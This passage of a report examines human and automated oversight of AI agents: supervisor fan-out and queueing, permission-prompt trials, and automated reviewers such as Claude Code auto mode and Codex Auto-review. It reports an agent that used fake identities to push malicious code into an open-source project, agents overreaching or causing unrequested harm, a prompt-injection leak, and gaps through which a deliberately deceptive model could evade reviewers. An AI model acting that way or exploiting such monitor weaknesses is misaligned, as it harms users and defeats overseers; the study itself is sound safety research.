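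Independent sensing would have helped the 737 MAX, but extra sensors are not always independent. Air France 447 had several airspeed probes, and ice blocked them at about the same time. Auto GCAS needs no additional sensors, according to Skoog. It relies on continuous checks meant to stop it from acting on bad data. More generally, then, the machine must be able to detect when its information is wrong and hold back.

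The machine's action has to be visible to anyone who might work against it. At Überlingen both crews could hear the advisories, but the controller could not, and he repeated an order that contradicted one of them. Visibility matters less when nobody can interfere. The F-16 recovery worked even though the student's instructor could not tell, until they watched the recording, whether the student or the system had pulled the aircraft up.

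An override is useful only if the person can cope with what follows. The Ethiopian crew's switches worked as intended but left the crew with a stabilizer they could not move. An override can also be too easy to use, as the 0.3-second input showed. And when the machine has better information, a person who can overrule it may make things worse, as the Tupolev's crew did.

### Could an AI agent meet these conditions?

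Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent to keep its website running and lets it block any engineer's command that it considers harmful. An engineer tries to delete a table of old orders. The agent suspects that another program still needs the table, so it blocks the command.

The agent could meet the conditions about visibility and override. A program outside the model could record every refusal, notify the engineer and let her release the command, as long as the agent could not alter that program.

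The other conditions are much harder to meet. "Keep the website running" is a broad task, and nobody can test every way an agent might interpret it. The agent also cannot easily wait until the last moment. An F-16's computer can calculate when it must pull up because it has a map of the ground and a model of the aircraft, but there is no comparable map of the ways to damage a business. The agent would have to intervene early, on a guess, against someone who may have a good reason for what she is doing. It could consult logs, code and the database, but the same model would interpret all three, so one misunderstanding could distort every check.

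A narrow safety stop can meet all five conditions. Just before a command runs, a short program could count the customer records the command would delete and hold it if there were more than 1,000. The program would take the count from the database itself, refuse to act if it could not get one, show the number to the engineer and require a second, deliberate step to release the command. It could hold an agent's commands in the same way. Stock exchanges use similarly simple rules to halt trading automatically.

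LeClair and colleagues describe a small-aircraft system that combines both kinds of software in a design called run-time assurance. Complex software does the main job, and a simpler, better-tested component limits what it can do. In the shop, the agent could likewise do broad work without authority to overrule the engineers, while the narrow stop would have authority over both the agent and the engineers.

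However, the stop would catch only the mistakes its designers had thought of. If the agent set every price to zero, the program that counts deleted records would let the change through. Holding a command can also be unsafe, for example when the agent is trying to shut out an intruder. For such cases, the designers could choose an automatic response in advance, such as disconnecting the server.

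## How many agents can one person supervise?

Holding a risky command for an engineer to review helps only if she has time to look at it. She usually does if she runs one agent, but if she runs ten, some have to wait while she deals with the others. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise without the machines' performance dropping.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably before it needs attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then spends on it.

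fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a coding agent runs for 10 minutes between two-minute reviews, it takes up a sixth of its supervisor's time, so she can supervise 6 of them. If a new model does the same work ten times faster but each review still takes her two minutes, the agent runs for only one minute between reviews. It then takes up two thirds of her time, so she can supervise only 1.5 agents.

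Her faster agents don't get more done in total, either, because she still completes 30 reviews an hour and each review lets an agent do the same amount of work as before. Once reviewing takes up all her time, output depends only on how long a review takes and how much an agent does between reviews. Speed still helps a developer with a single agent, who would finish a cycle in three minutes instead of 12.

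### Faster robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots. In their main trials, eight people raced for prizes, each using 18 robots to find ten hidden targets in a maze. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment. It was 1.5 with robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 with robots that could plan a path around nearby ones. When the maze had fewer obstacles, fan-out with the planning robots rose to 9.1.

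They then changed the robots' speed. The last column below is speed multiplied by the number of robots moving, a rough measure of the ground they covered.

| Robot | Speed | Average number moving | Ground covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| Stops at obstacles | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

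Tripling the speed of the simplest robots increased the ground they covered by only about 5%, and people could not keep even one of them moving all the time. Making the bouncing robots five times as fast increased the ground they covered by about 80%. Olsen and Wood attribute this to people spending less time monitoring and switching between robots when fewer were active.

One weakness of the formula is that it treats interaction time as fixed. A supervisor has to choose which robot to help, remember or work out what it was doing, plan a solution and give the instruction. The first two steps take longer when she has more robots. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the second step is the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Software could choose the next robot for her, but it may choose badly. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, it will keep sending her to one with a broken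 wheel that she should abandon.

Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but the results were too high because people stepped in sooner, when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. Similarly, an agent that can work alone for an hour doesn't free its supervisor for an hour if she checks it every ten minutes.

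### Machines that wait without anyone noticing

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 10 minutes of neglect time, two minutes of interaction and no waiting, this again gives 6. If each agent also waits two minutes before the supervisor gets to it, the figure drops to 3.5.

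To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change the drones' plans when targets or threats changed. Waits averaged 81.5 seconds while the operator was working on a drone's problem, 35 seconds while a drone queued behind others, and 263.7 seconds when the operator did not realise that a drone needed help. Most of the waiting therefore happened while the operator was apparently free. Cummings and Mitchell inferred that an operator had not noticed a problem from a lack of activity at the controls, so they may have counted some silent thinking as inattention.

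Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, and everyone supervised four drones, so the predictions are calculated upper limits, not counts of what people managed. Cummings and Mitchell mention earlier simulations in which operators controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, with varying amounts of automation.

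A permission prompt should shorten the longest of these waits because it alerts the supervisor when an agent needs her. It doesn't help when an agent is confidently doing the wrong thing, because the agent then has no reason to ask.

### Why a busy supervisor falls behind

A fan-out of 6 leaves the supervisor in the first example no spare time, because six two-minute reviews fill every 12-minute cycle. She could keep up only if the agents finished exactly two minutes apart, but real requests bunch together and some take longer to review than others.

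The simplest model of a queue, which *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) explains, has one server, with random gaps between requests and random review times. If the server is busy for a share ρ of the time and a review takes s minutes on average, then

average number of requests waiting or under review = ρ / (1 − ρ)

average time from request to answer = s / (1 − ρ)

For two-minute reviews, this gives:

| Share of time the supervisor is busy | Requests waiting or under review | Minutes from request to answer |
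|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 20 |
| 95% | 19 | 40 |

When a supervisor goes from 80% to 90% busy, the delay doubles because she has half as much spare time to work off a backlog. New requests also keep arriving while she catches up.

Agents that stop until they get an answer send no new requests while they wait, so the queue can't grow without limit. If the run times and review times in the six-agent example vary randomly, the supervisor is busy 81% of the time, and a request waits nearly three minutes before she starts on it. With ten agents, she is busy 98% of the time and the wait exceeds eight minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This supervisor would exceed 70% with five agents.

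### The San Francisco power cut

Queue formulas like these assume that requests arrive independently, which was not the case in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would occasionally ask for human confirmation before choosing what to do.

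The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Fortune describes videos of cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of an intersection. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves.

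Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the delays, but a made-up example shows how quickly requests with a common cause can overwhelm a team. Suppose one employee normally gets 40 requests an hour and answers each in 30 seconds, so she is busy a third of the time. If 100 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits 50 minutes, a delay that no one could have predicted from her ordinary workload alone.

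The cars' positions also mattered. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and the requests had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also moves some decisions from people to the cars.

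Coding agents can produce the same kind of spike. If a shared test server fails, 20 agents may all ask whether they can skip the tests. The developer could save time by answering once for all of them, but a wrong answer would then affect 20 pieces of work.

### What Anthropic found among its own staff

Anthropic has studied how supervising agents affects its own employees. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, they used data including logs of AI use, employment records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews.

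By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. These figures exclude fully autonomous agents, so the total was higher. But agents can run in parallel and overnight, so the ratio does not mean that the average employee watched six at once. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's.

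Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how overloaded people are. If an agent works for an hour, asks a question at 6 pm and gets its answer at 9 the next morning, it has spent 94% of the session waiting, though its supervisor may just have gone home. Idle agents may not matter much either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

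The third figure is an estimate by Wilmers and colleagues that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They counted the tokens (the pieces of text that a model handles) in the output and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department: reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of that week's output.

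Nobody needs to read all of that output, because much of it is likely to be routine or repetitive. But 250 words a minute is an ordinary reading speed, and checking code for mistakes takes longer. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how long proper oversight would take, but it shows that engineers cannot oversee agents by reading everything, so they have to choose what to read or let software choose for them.

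Anthropic's employees have responded by spending more time managing agents, which rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hochstein describes staff using one agent to sort other agents' requests and one to review another's output. One engineer complained that agents made trivial requests sound as urgent as serious ones, like a child who wants a juice box opened as badly as another wants help with a bleeding finger. An agent that sorts requests could help, but it might also repeat the mistake of the software that keeps sending a supervisor to the robot with the broken wheel.

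Reading little of the agents' code does not seem to have ruined it. According to the *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* summary, Anthropic deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. That is reassuring about ordinary quality, but people only reverse mistakes they have found, and a rare disaster would barely affect the rate. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since it makes the agents, and one employee described constant pressure to use them for everything.

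### A model of a reviewer who tires

Fan-out and queue calculations assume that the supervisor's hundredth review is as good as her first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption. In Turan's simulation, a program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The chance that she judges a request reliably depends on ℓ, the number she has already handled:

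r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is her capacity, the number of requests she can handle without making mistakes. Each request beyond C lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she would be 80% reliable after 35 requests and 20% reliable from 65 onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Of these, 83 needed approval or blocking. A dangerous action could get through if the program didn't escalate it or if the tired reviewer approved it. The table compares escalating everything with the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

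| Reviewer's capacity (requests) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases because each request beyond the reviewer's capacity makes her less reliable on all the later ones. If 20 dangerous actions are still to come and one extra request lowers her reliability on each by two percentage points, an average of 0.4 more of them will get through. That request is then worth sending only if she has more than a 40% chance of catching something dangerous in it.

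Turan assumed the curve's shape, slope and floor rather than fitting them to any measured decline in real reviewers over a session. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that escalating less can be safer follows directly from assuming that reliability falls with load. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let the least danger through.

The amounts of danger in the table are no more reliable as forecasts. The scoring program's weakness on these difficult cases raises the figures, and the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect lowers them. One person also decided which actions counted as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, from pragmatic to cautious, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

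The reviewer in the model also never recovers, because her load only accumulates. If real reviewers recover after a break, or a colleague takes over when one reaches capacity, a team could safely escalate a larger share of actions than the table shows.

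## Do people catch a dangerous action when an AI agent asks permission?

Real people seem to miss most dangerous requests long before they have had time to tire, unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, which makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity. The main evidence is a trial in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated reviewer would take over most approvals in the company's coding agent.

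Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each tool call, on the same commands.

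The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic published these totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement between testers and reviewer. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

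If every command had needed approval from both a person and the automated reviewer, they would have blocked 943, six more than the reviewer alone. People caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. People are therefore a weaker backup than their overall catch rate suggests.

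Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many approval requests, would produce this pattern. But it is unclear from the announcement whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who had clicked fastest all along. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

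### How well does the trial represent real work?

None of the testers' own files were at stake, and someone working in a test environment may reasonably assume that nothing bad can happen there. A developer whose agent can reach her customers' database has more reason to read each command.

Other features of the trial may have made people more careful than usual. They knew someone was evaluating them, and many developers answer far more than 50 prompts in a week. Each session contained a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. In laboratory searches, people miss rare targets most often, but dangerous commands are presumably even rarer in ordinary work. It is therefore hard to say whether 13.6% is too low or too high for a typical developer.

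Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in an announcement promoting it. This casts more doubt on the reviewer's 89% than on the testers' 13.6%. Approving an obviously destructive command is a mistake whoever chose the command, but the automated reviewer would score well if the commands resembled those its designers had in mind. The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The trial is good evidence that people miss many dangerous commands, but weaker evidence of how much better the automated reviewer is.

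### Experiments in which people did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions. Among these participants, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, and 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

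This is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's trial, although a $12 insurance policy nobody ordered is less obviously wrong than a destructive command. The task was easier in other ways, because the prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were ones to refuse, and participants had no coding to do at the same time.

Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less careful. When unrequested actions came back to them for approval, they approved two thirds. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, a smaller share than the group that had set no rules. Yan recruited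 some of the second group separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The catch rate also depends on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user has to know where the contents came from to see the problem.

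Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt. In the table, d′ is the signal detection theory measure of sensitivity, calculated from the two columns before it.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 16 |
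| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 23 |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 39 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 33 |

People with fuller prompts refused more requests of both kinds, but they were also better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, as the higher d′ shows. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The prompts in those two rows took at least twice as long to answer as the short description and felt like more work. A supervisor who spent 33 seconds on each request and did nothing else could answer about 109 an hour, and in the experiment people still approved a quarter of the unsafe ones.

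Most real prompts resemble the first two rows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line. Even a short command can hide much of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

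The same paper analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of these. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. These counts cover only reported accidents, so they don't show how often either practice leads to harm.

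### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate is a weaker reason than the trial to doubt that people read the prompts, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, 13 times the rate for individual actions, so they evidently read plans. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the figure doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step.

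Many users no longer see some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Developers' own accounts are more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

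If half of Anthropic's testers had read their prompts carefully, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Either Salerno's respondents are more careful than the testers were, or some of them overestimate how carefully they read. The survey has no record of what its respondents approved, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones.

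Users chose how to work rather than being randomly assigned, and those who approved actions by hand may have done so because their work was riskier. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The flagging could also have created a difference. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with serious unrequested harm in ten of each, and the monitoring flagged all 20 harmful sessions. If it flagged 160 manually approved sessions in total but 420 automatically reviewed ones, perhaps because the latter ran longer, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for automatic review, even though both were equally safe. The real difference may well favour the automated reviewer, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

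### Do people stop overseeing, or oversee differently?

People who approve everything may have given up on oversight, or they may have moved from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, favours the second explanation. It found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.)

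Part of this increase may just reflect how each group works. A newcomer who approves every step can object at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off can object only by interrupting. The experienced users were also unusual in having completed 750 sessions within about five months, since the analysis covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. They interrupt fewer than one turn in ten.

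However, a low rate of intervention can also mean that the agent has improved and needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The evidence that people now concentrate on plans is stronger. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify decisions in about 400,000 sessions. It attributed to users about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. Messages from people who seemed expert in the task led to about 12, compared with five for novices, so the users best able to judge individual actions had more of them to judge per message.

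*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for "efficient, not perfect" oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52% said they checked the work afterwards.

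But people mostly intervene because the agent has misunderstood them, not because it is about to do something dangerous. In the February study, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 65% intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may be because agents misunderstand more often than they attempt something destructive. Even so, interruptions are poor evidence that users would catch a rare dangerous action.

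Wu and colleagues also found no signs that developers compensate for giving agents more freedom. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were also not reliably more careful when approving an agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so code review would not reveal it.

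Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were more careful about several sensitive types of action, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check. These results are self-reported and show correlation, not causation.

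People seem to have moved towards planning, watching and intervening, which probably works well when an agent spends ten minutes building the wrong thing. Watching doesn't replace a permission prompt when a single command can do the damage in half a second, because the watcher has no time to intervene, and many users have in effect stopped overseeing that kind of mistake.

### Reviewing finished work

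A developer who waits until the agent has finished has more time to look for mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use that time by giving 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

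Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Better programmers caught more, but experience with agents made no difference.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

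Showing people what they missed looks more promising. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the rise. In the laboratory searches for rare targets, feedback made people less inclined to report a target, but here many participants learned from it that they had overlooked something.

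Human review has also stopped a serious attempted attack outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a hacking challenge. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people's vigilance.

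The maintainer was in a better position than most people who answer permission prompts. The code came from a stranger, and turning down contributions is a normal part of a maintainer's job. A developer who gets a permission prompt is answering her own agent, usually in the middle of a task that a refusal would delay. The case shows that a person can catch a determined agent, but not how often people do, since a malicious contribution that a reviewer accepted might never be discovered.

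## What can oversee an agent that acts faster than people can review?

The maintainer who refused the malicious code had time to read it, but a developer whose agent runs hundreds of commands an hour doesn't have time to decide on each one. She can give that authority to another program, set limits in advance, or make sure that she can still reverse what the agent has done.

### Automated reviewers

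By November 12, 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks the agent's riskier tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains which calls the classifier checks. Calls that only read or search run immediately. Edits inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that records changes to files. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to the classifier unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing them. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

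The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach it. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Even so, the classifier did worse when Anthropic gave it everything. When it received only the tool calls, it missed fewer actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

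More than twenty default rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, weakening security settings and bypassing a review. For example, if someone asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier blocks it from deleting shared branches, because she may mean only the copies of the code on her own computer.

A blocked agent is told why and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if nobody is there. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. The classifier has authority over the agent, but the user can switch the classifier off.

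The check has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and the model reasons through a case only if the filter objects.

| Test cases | What Anthropic measured | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

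The second stage makes the system usable, since the filter alone would block about one harmless action in twelve, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

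To test the classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an equivalent called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and a separate agent reviews its requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer method in four of the denied cases and asked the user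 in the other three.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overreached. Unlike Claude's classifier, it sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which gives it more context but also more text that could mislead it. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user may approve a denied action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the action again and can still refuse it if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

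Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could make agents harm their users. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so we can learn little from the test about what the classifier adds. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which suggests that the sandbox and reviewer together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

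### Complacency and shared blind spots

There is little evidence yet on whether people grow complacent about automated reviewers. Writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One engineer runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. Auto mode is meant to let people watch less, but people in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment missed failures when they had other tasks, and these users also have other tasks. But one user returns to manual review for live infrastructure, and another does so for comments on colleagues' code.

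Users might also learn to distrust the reviewer's warnings. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the March error rates, out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, so users might get into the habit of overruling them.

The agent and the reviewer may also share blind spots, especially if one company trained both. An agent mostly proposes actions that seem reasonable to it, and they may also seem reasonable to a similar model. Claude's classifier missed real overreach three times as often as invented leaks. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but leaks may just be easier to recognise. A better test would give one agent's mistakes to reviewers from several companies and compare what each reviewer missed.

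Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

### Limits set beforehand

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Automated reviewers mainly reduce the likelihood, while sandboxes and narrow permissions limit the damage. An agent without a password for a customer database can't delete its records, however badly the agent misunderstands its task. People exercise authority by choosing these limits, which a program can enforce immediately.

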